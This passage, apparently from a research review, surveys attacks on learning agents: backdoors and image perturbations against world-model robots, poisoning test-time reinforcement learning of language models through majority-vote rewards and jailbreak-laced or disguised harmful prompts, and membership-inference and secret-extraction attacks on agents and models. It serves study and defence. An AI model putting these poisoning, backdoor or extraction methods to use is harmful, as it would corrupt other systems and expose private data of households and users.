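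| Agent and task | Random patch | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Humanoid-Walk | 3% | 70% |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 0% | 63% |
| DreamerV3, Dog-Run | 0% | 10% |
| DreamerV3, Breakout | 97% | 99% |
| TD-MPC2, Cheetah-Run | 9% | 98% |
| TD-MPC2, Walker-Walk | 2% | 92% |

In Breakout and three other Atari games, a random patch did nearly as much damage, so those results are weak evidence about the method. Duan and colleagues also report a success rate, but it counts every episode in which the return fell at all, so a harmless patch would count as successful about half the time by chance. Blurring or compressing the images weakened the attack without stopping it.

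*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for harmful changes to the images by trying different attack methods and settings, starting with ones that worked on similar tasks. Against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, it caused an average normalised reward drop of 1.03, compared with 0.50 for the better of two simpler searches. On 20 DeepMind Control tasks, the drop was 0.68, compared with 0.35. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because in a separate Atari test the full method caused a drop of only 0.67, and a version without its two main search aids caused a drop of 0.62.

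In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 tasks and found that an attacker's changes to the images did the most harm when they were early or frequent. Simple image filters recovered little performance once the attacker took them into account.

Neither TRAP nor WMAttack aims to make the agent take a chosen action. A company can also make these attacks harder by securing the link between the robot's camera and its computer, but that wouldn't stop a guest from bringing a magenta ball into the room.

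### What it costs to remove the backdoor

*TrojanWorld* adapted three existing defences to DreamerV3 and tested them on Finger Spin. Fine-Pruning removes parts of the network that show little activity on clean data, then retrains the rest. SHINE uses explanations of the agent's decisions to find features linked to the trigger, then retrains the agent to rely on them less. Neural Cleanse, which also failed against BadEncoder, reconstructs the trigger so that a filter can remove it from the images.

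| Defence | Normal return | Cost in normal return | Task loss with sphere | Deviation, sphere in view | Deviation, sphere gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | – | 50% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-Pruning, 5% | 646 | 1% | 31% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-Pruning, 15% | 614 | 6% | 28% | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | 33% | 54% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | 0% | 50% | 0.019 | 0.007 |

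After pruning, the sphere's influence on the agent didn't last as long, but the sphere still controlled the agent while it was in view. SHINE reduced the normal return by a third and removed none of the backdoor. These results come from one agent on one task, so they don't show that the defences would fail everywhere.

Riaño and colleagues tested how hard a buyer has to retrain a world model to remove their backdoor. They fine-tuned backdoored and clean models on clean data, then trained a new actor on each. On Walker walk, the returns were:

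| Learning rate | Backdoored model, normal | Backdoored model, with trigger | Clean model, normal | Clean model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

Only the most aggressive retraining removed the backdoor, and it reduced the return to about a third below normal. The same retraining ruined the clean model and, with less clean data, the backdoored model as well.

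Repairs to the planner had mixed results. On Reacher, fine-tuning reduced the share of triggered steps that closely followed the target from 95% to 39% without lowering success when the trigger was absent. Also distilling knowledge from a fine-tuned copy reduced that share to 27%, but success without the trigger fell from 78% to 67%. With the trigger present, success stayed at 8% or less after both repairs, compared with 52% for the clean model.

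A buyer could try to detect the trigger instead of repairing the model. STRIP blends each new image with clean ones and checks whether the planned action stays the same, since a strong trigger still works after blending. It detected the red patch perfectly (AUC 1.00) but did worse against a faint noise pattern (0.72). It also runs the planner several extra times per step, which is too slow for real-time control. Checking the encoder's output is faster, and it detected both triggers perfectly. Riaño and colleagues then trained a backdoor to evade this check. Detection fell to chance, and the trigger still hijacked 96% of episodes.

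Even with a perfect detector, designers would still have to decide what the robot should do after a detection. An image classifier can withhold its output, but a moving robot may need a safe way to stop, and stopping suddenly isn't safe everywhere.

Curiosity could help defeat the backdoor in *When the World Lies*, judging from its design. Suppose the robot earns a bonus for the world model's prediction errors, and the trigger stays in view. After the target action, the model predicts $z^*$ and the encoder outputs $z^*$, so the bonus is close to zero. After any other action, the model predicts the bad state but the encoder still outputs $z^*$, so the bonus is large. The robot therefore has a reason to try other actions, and the resulting data could correct the model. This works only if the robot meets the trigger while it is still learning. A robot that takes the target action produces almost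 no prediction errors, so the error monitoring that Riaño and colleagues consider promising would have to raise an alarm when the trigger first appears.

### From the simulator to a real room

White-box access is a reasonable assumption in these attacks because the supplier trained the model. The supplier also has to know how the buyer will use it, because a backdoor for one kind of decision module may not work on another, and the same motor command has different effects on different robots. Someone also has to put the trigger in front of the robot at the right time.

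The simulated trigger was easier to recognise than a real object would be. The sphere always had the same colour, nothing could collide with it, and the agents saw it in images of 64 by 64 pixels. *TrojanWorld* acknowledges that changes in lighting and moving objects were not tested. In an R2-Dreamer drawer-opening task, moving the sphere by 2 centimetres left the task loss at 100% or reduced it to as little as 67%, depending on the direction, and raised the deviation from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51. A guest who puts a ball on the floor may miss the intended spot by much more than that. A supplier could train with more varied positions and lighting, but nobody has measured how well this would work.

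Backdoors that don't involve a world model have worked on real robots, including the one that Daze plants through a malicious simulator. *TrapVLA* (2026) put a backdoor in a vision-language-action model and ran 30 trials per condition on a real robot arm. Its triggers were words in the instruction, so lighting and camera angle couldn't obscure them.

Both attacks also teach the agent only to repeat one fixed action. That might be enough to drive a wheeled robot into a glass door, but making the tidying robot unlock the front door would take a series of different movements that depend on where the robot is. Neither group of researchers tried to produce such a series.

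## What happens when a language model rewards its own agreement?

Someone attacking a robot's training has to get an object in front of its camera or change its recordings. A language model that trains on agreement among its own answers may be easier to attack, because anyone who can send it questions can affect its training. The model has no answer key, so training treats its most common answer to each question as correct, even if that answer is wrong or harmful.

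### From votes to rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the correct answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers 64 times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
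3. Responses that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Training on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority vote raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems. In another test, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original majority vote, so the method can do more than copy that vote.

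Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, and that the model's samples are independent and each right with probability $p$. The majority of 15 samples is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k},$$

which is about 79% for $p = 0.6$ and 21% for $p = 0.4$. Training therefore usually strengthens whichever answer already leads.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how quickly the lead can grow. If the majority answer has probability $q$, one round of training can raise it to at most

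$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. With $e^{1/\beta} = 1.5$, an answer that starts at 0.60 could reach 0.69 after one round, 0.77 after two and 0.99 after ten. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

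Early votes matter a lot in this example. If the right answer has probability 0.6 but loses the first vote by chance, one full round lowers its probability to 0.5 and erases its lead.

### Which mistakes more samples can fix

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong label. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or its most likely answer is right but happens to lose the vote. In the two-answer case, the probability of a wrong label is

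$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}.$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, $V$ is the probability that the vote goes against the model's most likely answer, and $m$ is the number of samples. Taking more samples shrinks $V$ exponentially and leaves $B$ unchanged:

| Samples | Majority right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
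| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Sampling more answers makes the majority less likely to be wrong by chance, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, it makes that answer win more reliably. It is impossible to tell a right majority from a wrong one by the model's votes alone, because both can be equally confident. In one run on AIME 2025, Wang and colleagues saw agreement rise to nearly 100% while the labels stayed almost entirely wrong, and the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero.

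Most maths problems have many possible answers, which makes a wrong label less harmful than in the two-answer example. Suppose 3 of 20 responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 17 give 17 different wrong answers. The label is wrong, but those 17 responses still correctly earn 0. With only two possible answers, a wrong label would make all 20 rewards wrong. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of labels were right but 92% of rewards were.

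The drawback is that a weak majority can have an outsized effect on training. The usual algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of responses. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction $f$ of the responses earn the reward, each of them gets a rescaled reward of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This is 2.4 when 3 out of 20 responses agree, but only 0.33 when 18 do.

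An attacker could ask the model each of many questions repeatedly, find those on which it is confidently wrong, and submit them for training. Hard questions would be good candidates, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. The damage might not spread beyond those questions, though. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong, it became certain of the wrong answers but still improved on two other maths tests.

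### Damage that average scores hide

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems across three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy dropped on 21.6%. The losses didn't show in average scores because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

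How often performance worsened depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of a set of 500 maths problems, even though its overall accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. The models rarely recovered on these problems, because once a wrong answer is consistently the most common, the right one no longer earns a reward.

The size of the training set also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse, in which the model agreed with itself more and more but its accuracy fell. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, to about 1,000 steps at best. A service that trains continually on a large stream of users' questions is therefore riskier than one that adapts briefly to a small set.

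### Adding harmful requests

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some of the training questions are harmful. They used five small chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a set of competition maths problems called AMC. For every ten maths problems, they added six jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

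A separate model judged how often each trained model gave a harmful response to jailbreaks that weren't in its training set. The table shows this rate before and after training, for three collections of jailbreaks. The last column gives maths accuracy before training, after training on maths alone, and after training on the three mixed sets:

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Maths: before / maths only / mixed |
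|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 8.0% / 14.8% / 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 24.0% / 37.7% / 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 6.2% / 10.8% / 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 22.0% / 31.5% / 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 6.5% / 14.0% / 0.0–9.0% |

The models became safer in 13 of the 15 cases and more harmful in one. Training on maths alone cut Llama 3B's rate on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%, a bigger drop than with the mixed set, so not all of the improvement came from the jailbreaks.

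Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. This fits the result for Qwen 1.5B, which usually complied with the Llama artifacts before training and complied even more often afterward, but not the result for Qwen 0.5B, whose compliance fell from 74% to zero.

The paper attributes the stronger rise in safety to the way the program extracts answers, which is to take the last word or symbol of each response as its vote. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 48 of 64 responses are harmful but all end differently, and the other 16 are refusals with the same ending, the refusals win the vote. A different way of extracting answers could therefore change the results.

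Training with jailbreaks in the data led to lower maths accuracy than training without them in all 15 cases, even though the researchers trained for longer on the mixed sets to keep the amount of maths the same. An attacker who only wanted to make the model less useful would therefore have succeeded every time. All three Llama models sometimes ended up worse than before training, and some began to reuse stock phrases, such as calling a question a classic problem whose answer is 0.

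Harmless prompts could also make the models less safe. When the researchers replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. They suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

The researchers then designed inputs that combined a harmful request with a maths problem, so that the reward for agreeing on the maths also reinforced the harmful response. In the strongest case, Llama 8B's rate of harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. The attack was less reliable with other sources of harmful requests. In one test, Llama 8B became more harmful for about 100 steps and then returned to its original rate. In another, a Qwen model became no more harmful but stopped improving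 at maths.

This attacker needs only to submit prompts, but those prompts must make up a large share of the training data, since jailbreaks were more than a third of the mixed training set. The mixed sets had only about 130 prompts, so a small training set offers no protection against this attack.

### Filters, weights and limits

The simplest defence is to filter what earns a reward. Khattar and colleagues gave no reward whenever the majority answer wasn't a number. With ordinary jailbreaks, this prevented both the change in safety and the drop in maths performance for Qwen 0.5B. It failed against the specially designed inputs on both Qwen models, because the responses to them also ended in a number. A developer could instead screen out harmful prompts before training, but this would let through the ordinary instructions that also made the models less safe.

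Other defences give less weight to unreliable votes. Yan and colleagues reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% using the original method, though a smaller model did slightly worse on one of five tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the rescaled rewards with fixed values of +1 or −1, so a weak majority no longer causes an extra-large update.

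Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when agreement among the model's answers is low. They also store responses to questions on which the answers once all agreed, and train on these again if a later vote contradicts them. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Storing old responses could do harm, though, if an attacker has already made the model's answers agree on a wrong one.

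Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes, which requires no answer key. While the majority answer keeps changing, they shrink its reward and give a small reward to other common answers. If the model then settles on one answer to a contested question, they skip some of the updates for that question. With this method, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

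These three groups tested their weights and limits on ordinary questions, without an attacker. The defences mainly address weak or changing majorities, so a harmful response that wins a large, steady majority could still get past them. Khattar and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding one might weaken their attack, but He and colleagues found that adjusting this penalty didn't prevent collapse on ordinary questions.

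*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to correct strong wrong majorities. It makes a second copy of the model unlearn the leading answer, then chooses the answer with the best combined score:

$$S(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the answer's probabilities before and after unlearning. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while the right one rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.34, so the right answer wins. The paper's proof assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer and preserves the right one, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows which is which.

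Outside evidence is the most direct remedy for a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that an external tool has verified, and He and colleagues recommend rewards based on running code or checking formal proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that without such evidence, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. But a calculator can check only the maths in a specially designed input, so the developer would need a separate safety check for the rest of the response.

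### Paid for surprise or for consensus

Rewards for agreement and curiosity bonuses both come from the learner itself, but they encourage opposite behavior. A curiosity bonus such as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of an observation, is larger for unlikely observations. Some language models instead train on the average of $\log \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each token of its own response, so likely responses receive higher rewards. Majority voting has a similar effect because it rewards the most common answer.

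A curious agent's observations can expose its false beliefs, but a majority vote only compares the model's answers with one another. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer, a correct answer earns no reward because it disagrees with the majority.

Random noise can hold a curious agent's attention, but it gives a language model little to agree on, so an attacker needs a different approach. To trap a curious robot with a noisy screen, the attacker has to keep the screen running. But once most of a language model's answers to a question are the same wrong answer, that majority can keep growing after the attacker leaves, as long as the model keeps training on the same questions.

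## What does a trained agent reveal about its data?

Unlike poisoning, which puts false information into an agent, a privacy attack extracts true information from it, and the attacker doesn't need access during training. If the robot company publishes its agent's weights, or just sells the robot, an outsider can study how the agent behaves and infer details about the homes and people in the recordings it was trained on.

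The best-studied privacy attack is membership inference. The attacker already has a record, such as a clip of one family's kitchen, and wants to know whether the agent trained on it. The clip's presence in the training data can itself be sensitive. If the data came from a trial for people with dementia, for example, a match would show that the family took part. People can also use this test to check whether a company trained on their recordings without permission.

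### Scoring a guess

An attack scores each record, for instance by how closely the agent's behaviour matches it. Researchers usually summarise the results as an AUC, the probability that a random record from the training data (a member) scores higher than a random record from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

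Even an attack with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the records it flags if members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 clips, of which 100 were in the training data. If the attack catches 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 99 of its 169 flags are false. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 58 members and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest, or about 10 clips. Many studies therefore also report the share of members an attack catches at a very low false-alarm rate.

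### Records that nobody selected

People usually choose what goes into a training set, but a curious agent collects its own data, and its exploration bonus leads it towards things it has rarely seen. In a home, those could include a visitor's face, a box of medicine or a letter left open on a table. Nobody decided to record these things, and the people in the recordings may not know the recordings exist.

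The recordings also come in linked sequences called trajectories. Each trajectory contains the observations and actions from one run, which can last hundreds of steps. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that a robot's trajectories can contain private spaces, household routines and episodes of patient care. Blurring a face in one frame doesn't hide the layout of the flat or when the family goes to bed.

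Linked steps also give the attacker more evidence. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that each step of a member trajectory scores $d$ standard deviations higher on average than a step from a non-member. If the attacker averages $n$ steps, and the random errors of any two steps have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right),$$

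where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 0.3$, a single step gives an AUC of only 0.58. Averaging 100 steps raises it to 0.98 if their errors are independent, and to 0.74 if the correlation is 0.1. Correlated errors therefore make averaging less useful, though an attacker may also be able to exploit the order of the steps.

### Recovering a floor plan from a policy

An attacker may be more interested in the place where an agent trained than in any single recording. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent trained on one small grid map kept taking the same detour after they removed every obstacle. The agent had memorised a route instead of learning to navigate, so its actions revealed where the walls had been.

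To test how much an attacker could recover, they generated 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells and trained agents to reach a goal in each. The agents sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query a finished policy but not read its weights. The attacker also knew the reward, the possible observations and actions, and a few rules of architecture, such as that walls are one cell thick. The attack searched for the map as follows:

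1. It generated a set of random maps that obeyed the rules.
2. It trained an agent on each map and compared that agent's actions with the victim's.
3. It kept the maps with the closest match, combined pairs of maps and randomly changed a few cells.
4. It repeated this many times from eight different starting sets and kept the best map overall.

The attack recovered 95.8% of cells, or about 47 of 49, when the policy revealed the probability of every action. It recovered 89.6%, or about 44, from a different kind of agent that revealed only its chosen action. Trying random maps for slightly longer recovered 69% and 61% in the same two cases, so the search made the attack much more accurate.

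A real home would be much harder to reconstruct, because these maps were tiny and the attacker knew almost everything else about the task. Pan and colleagues also note that different environments can produce the same policy, in which case the attacker cannot tell them apart by any search.

Their second attack picks the training environment from a short list. The attacker trains agents in every candidate environment, measures how each agent performs in all of them, and teaches a classifier to recognise the pattern:

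| Simulated task | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Body weight, joint friction or motor strength | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| Half Cheetah | Body weight, joint friction or motor strength | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | A setting for how the body rotates | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| Car racing | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

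Friction sounds harmless, but it can reveal what a road is made of or what the weather was like during training.

Pan and colleagues suggest that agents which cope with many environments will reveal less about any one of them, but they didn't test this. If they are right, training the robot across many test flats is less of a concern than later adapting it to one buyer's home, where memorising the floor plan is useful.

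### Recognising one trajectory

Pan and colleagues thought membership inference didn't apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent gathers its data while it learns. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) instead studied agents that learn from a fixed batch of recordings. Their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first black-box membership attack on deep reinforcement learning.

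In this set-up, one agent explores and records trajectories, and a second agent trains on the recordings with an algorithm called BCQ. The attacker sees only the trained agent's actions. To learn how to recognize trajectories an agent was trained on, the attacker trains "shadow" agents on other recordings, where it knows which trajectories were used. A classifier then compares two action sequences that begin in the same state, one from the candidate trajectory and one from the trained agent. It doesn't use observations or rewards.

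The tests used three simulated walking robots. The attack's accuracy (its share of correct guesses, which isn't directly comparable with AUC) exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for batches of trajectories. But with batches of five trajectories or fewer on Hopper, the batch attack did worse than the single-trajectory attack, possibly because the two attacks used different kinds of network.

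Longer trajectories made the attack more accurate, but they also produced more skilful agents, so the improvement could come from length, skill or both. To test correlation between steps more directly, Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on sequences assembled from random steps across the whole batch, and its accuracy dropped significantly. This suggests that the original order of the steps shaped how the trained agent moved, even though BCQ shuffles them during training. But the test also mixed steps from different trajectories, so the loss of order may not explain the whole drop.

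BCQ may reveal more about its training data than most algorithms do. It favours valuable actions that resemble the recorded ones, to keep the agent out of situations the data don't cover. An agent that is free to act differently from its recordings might be harder to match to them.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Vision-language-action models copy recorded movements even more directly. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, OpenVLA and π0-fast, on half of the demonstrations in each of four robot benchmarks and held out the other half as non-members. For OpenVLA, each training half had only about 200 trajectories.

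Their most practical attack shows the model a recorded image and instruction, then compares the model's action $\hat a$ with the recorded action $a$:

$$\text{score} = -\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_1 .$$

A small difference suggests that the model trained on that step. The attacker needs the complete record but not the model's weights or probabilities. The attack's average AUC on OpenVLA was 0.92. It caught 70% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 58% at 0.1%. The earlier example with 10,000 clips uses these rates.

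The leak appeared early in fine-tuning. On one benchmark, it developed like this:

| Fine-tuning steps | AUC for single steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 and later | 0.92–0.93 |

The robot completed 60% of its tasks after 1,000 steps and about 70% later, so stopping early would make it somewhat less capable and still leave an AUC of 0.80.

Whole trajectories were easier to identify, as the averaging formula predicts. Averaging the action error over a trajectory gave an AUC of about 1.00 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on π0-fast. Another attack needed no recorded actions and used only the smoothness of the model's movements. It scored 0.999 on OpenVLA but between 0.55 and 0.66 on π0-fast, so smoothness isn't a reliable clue for every model.

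An attack may work less well when the attacker doesn't know the original instruction. One attack that used the model's confidence in its own action had an average AUC of 0.84 on OpenVLA. When Peng and colleagues replaced the instruction with a generic question, the AUC fell to 0.50.

None of the defences Peng and colleagues tried solved the problem. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but badly hurt performance, because a robot needs precise movements. Randomly switching off parts of the network while the robot acted lowered the AUC to 0.72, and the robot completed 67% of tasks. Choosing actions with some randomness kept success at 72% to 74% but lowered the AUC only to 0.85. These models saw a small set of demonstrations many times, which encourages memorisation. They did not test whether the much larger pretraining sets leak as badly.

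### Secrets that outlast a deletion

An agent can also leak data from its memory. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act as world models for computer agents. Before the agent runs a command, the world model predicts what the computer would display. The model keeps the full history of earlier commands and results in its context, the text it reads before each prediction.

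Suppose the agent writes a temporary password to a file and then deletes the file. The password is still in the world model's history, so a later prediction could reproduce it. An attacker who can't see the predictions might trick the agent into repeating them, or could watch whether the agent runs a command. If the predicted result of a command depends on one bit of a secret, the agent's decision whether to run it reveals that bit. Extracting a 128-bit key this way would take at least 128 decisions, and more if the predictions were unreliable.

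Imgrund and colleagues argue that this attack is possible but did not test it. Their experiments examined whether 700 short scripts could make two world models predict the wrong result. One group of 100 scripts contained misleading instructions, which an attacker might also use to extract the history. Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the correct output for 96% of these scripts and Meta's Code World Model for 55%, although some errors may have been unrelated to the instructions.

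A stored history is easier to clean than weights, because a developer can delete the relevant entries without retraining the agent. But the developer has to know that the history exists, and some agents depend on theirs. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, built curious agents that look up similar past experiences at every step, from the latest 100,000 they have stored. A company that published a working copy of such an agent would have to publish the stored experiences too.

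Zhao and colleagues offer an optional last step that trains an ordinary network to imitate the agent, so that the store is no longer needed. They added this step to save computation, not to protect privacy. The new network trains for 200 passes over the stored experiences, and Peng and colleagues found strong leaks in models trained repeatedly to copy a small dataset. The new network's weights might therefore still contain some information from the store, though nobody tested this.

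### What a purely curious agent might give away

None of the attacks described here targeted an agent trained only by curiosity. The results for robots and BCQ may not carry over to such an agent, because those agents learned to act like their recordings. A curious agent stops earning a bonus for its early actions once their outcomes become familiar, so its final policy may act quite differently from its early data. Comparing the policy's actions with those in the early data would then reveal little about that data.

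The networks that compute the bonus could reveal much more. RND's error is low for familiar views, so anyone with both of its networks could test whether the robot had seen a place. If photographs of one family's kitchen produced an error of 0.02, and photographs of similar kitchens produced 0.30, the robot had probably been in that kitchen. The error is also low for new views that look like old ones, so an attacker could probably identify a place more easily than a particular recording.

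The company can fix this leak simply by leaving the RND networks out of the download, because the finished policy doesn't need them. A planning agent can't work without its world model, so the company has to include it, and the attacker could use the world model's loss in the same way. They might not even need a candidate recording, because they could start from a picture of the hallway and use the model to predict what lies behind each door.

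### Do rewards leak less than examples?

Language models allow a more direct comparison between copying and learning from rewards. Training a model to copy raises the probability of each token in a given solution. With verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solution and a program checks the final answer. Training never shows the model the reference solution, so the model may have less to memorise.

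Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained the same model both ways and matched how often it met each question. They used 64 members and 64 non-members from a set of maths problems. Their attack measured how probable the model found the reference solution:

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Copying, one pass | 0.66 |
| Copying, two passes | 0.91 |
| Rewards, 10 steps | 0.49 |
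| Rewards, 20 steps | 0.49 |

Reward training made the reference solutions less likely, but by almost the same amount for members and non-members, so the change didn't reveal which were members.

The model's accuracy did give weak evidence of membership. It rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). With so few questions, the true effect could be very small.

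An earlier audit found a much stronger trace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compared a trained model with the version from before reward training. They sampled eight answers per question from each version and looked for two kinds of change. The first was how often the answers were correct. The second was how much the model's token probabilities had shifted, which they measured partly by averaging

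$$r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}},$$

over the tokens of the trained model's answers. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.8 adds about 0.19, and an unchanged token adds nothing. A classifier then combined these measures. Across two model sizes and two training algorithms, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84. Attacks based on the likelihood of a text scored at most 0.65, and most were below 0.60.

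The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Likelihood attacks did poorly in both, and both found that reward training affected behaviour differently on members than on non-members. The reward depends on the final answer, so training should not particularly favour the wording of the reference solution over another correct route. It should make the model succeed more often on the training questions, which Liu and colleagues measured directly.

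The amount of training probably explains much of the remaining difference. Dai and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of two passes, while a full run by Liu and colleagues lasted 60. The audit also performed near chance early in training, and its AUC rose as the model improved more on the training questions than on others. The faint trace in the 2026 study may reflect an early stage of the same process.

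Another result supports the explanation about wording. Dai and colleagues also tested a membership attack that trains the model with a reward for reconstructing the candidate's reference solution. This training lowered the likelihood of the solutions, but by less for members. On one set of competition problems, the drop for members was smaller by about 0.18 in log-probability per token, equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 in each token's probability. Reward training can therefore affect the likelihood of a particular text if the reward depends on that text.

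How much a question leaks also depends on whether the model learned anything from it. Liu and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's success before and after training:

| Questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after | 0.49–0.55 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

If every answer to a question earns the same reward, training doesn't favor any of them, so there is little evidence in the agent that it was trained on the question. This protects the data when questions are easy, but the owner of a private set of such questions couldn't use the audit to prove that a company had trained on them.

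The auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, token probabilities and a way to check answers. In the main tests, the auditor had labelled examples from the same source as the training data as well, but caught only 7% to 15% of the training examples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Learning from rewards seems to leak less than copying after a similar, short amount of training, but longer training can still make many of the questions identifiable.

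### Students that write their own answers

Some developers combine the two approaches. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The teacher's input may include a confidential reference answer that the student never receives. For example, a hospital could give the teacher doctors' notes and the student only the case descriptions.

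Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found that such students still reveal which records the teacher used. The reference answer itself was a poor clue. On one maths model, an attack based on its likelihood had an AUC of 0.52. Lu and colleagues instead sampled new answers from the student and compared its token probabilities with those of eight models trained on similar data without the candidate records. For each token they computed

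$$\text{gap} = \log p_{\text{student}} - \max_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability from the $k$-th comparison model. If the student gives a token probability 0.6 and no comparison model goes above 0.3, the gap is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Negative gaps count for much less in the final score. In the same maths experiment, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so an ordinary average over all tokens would hide most of the evidence.

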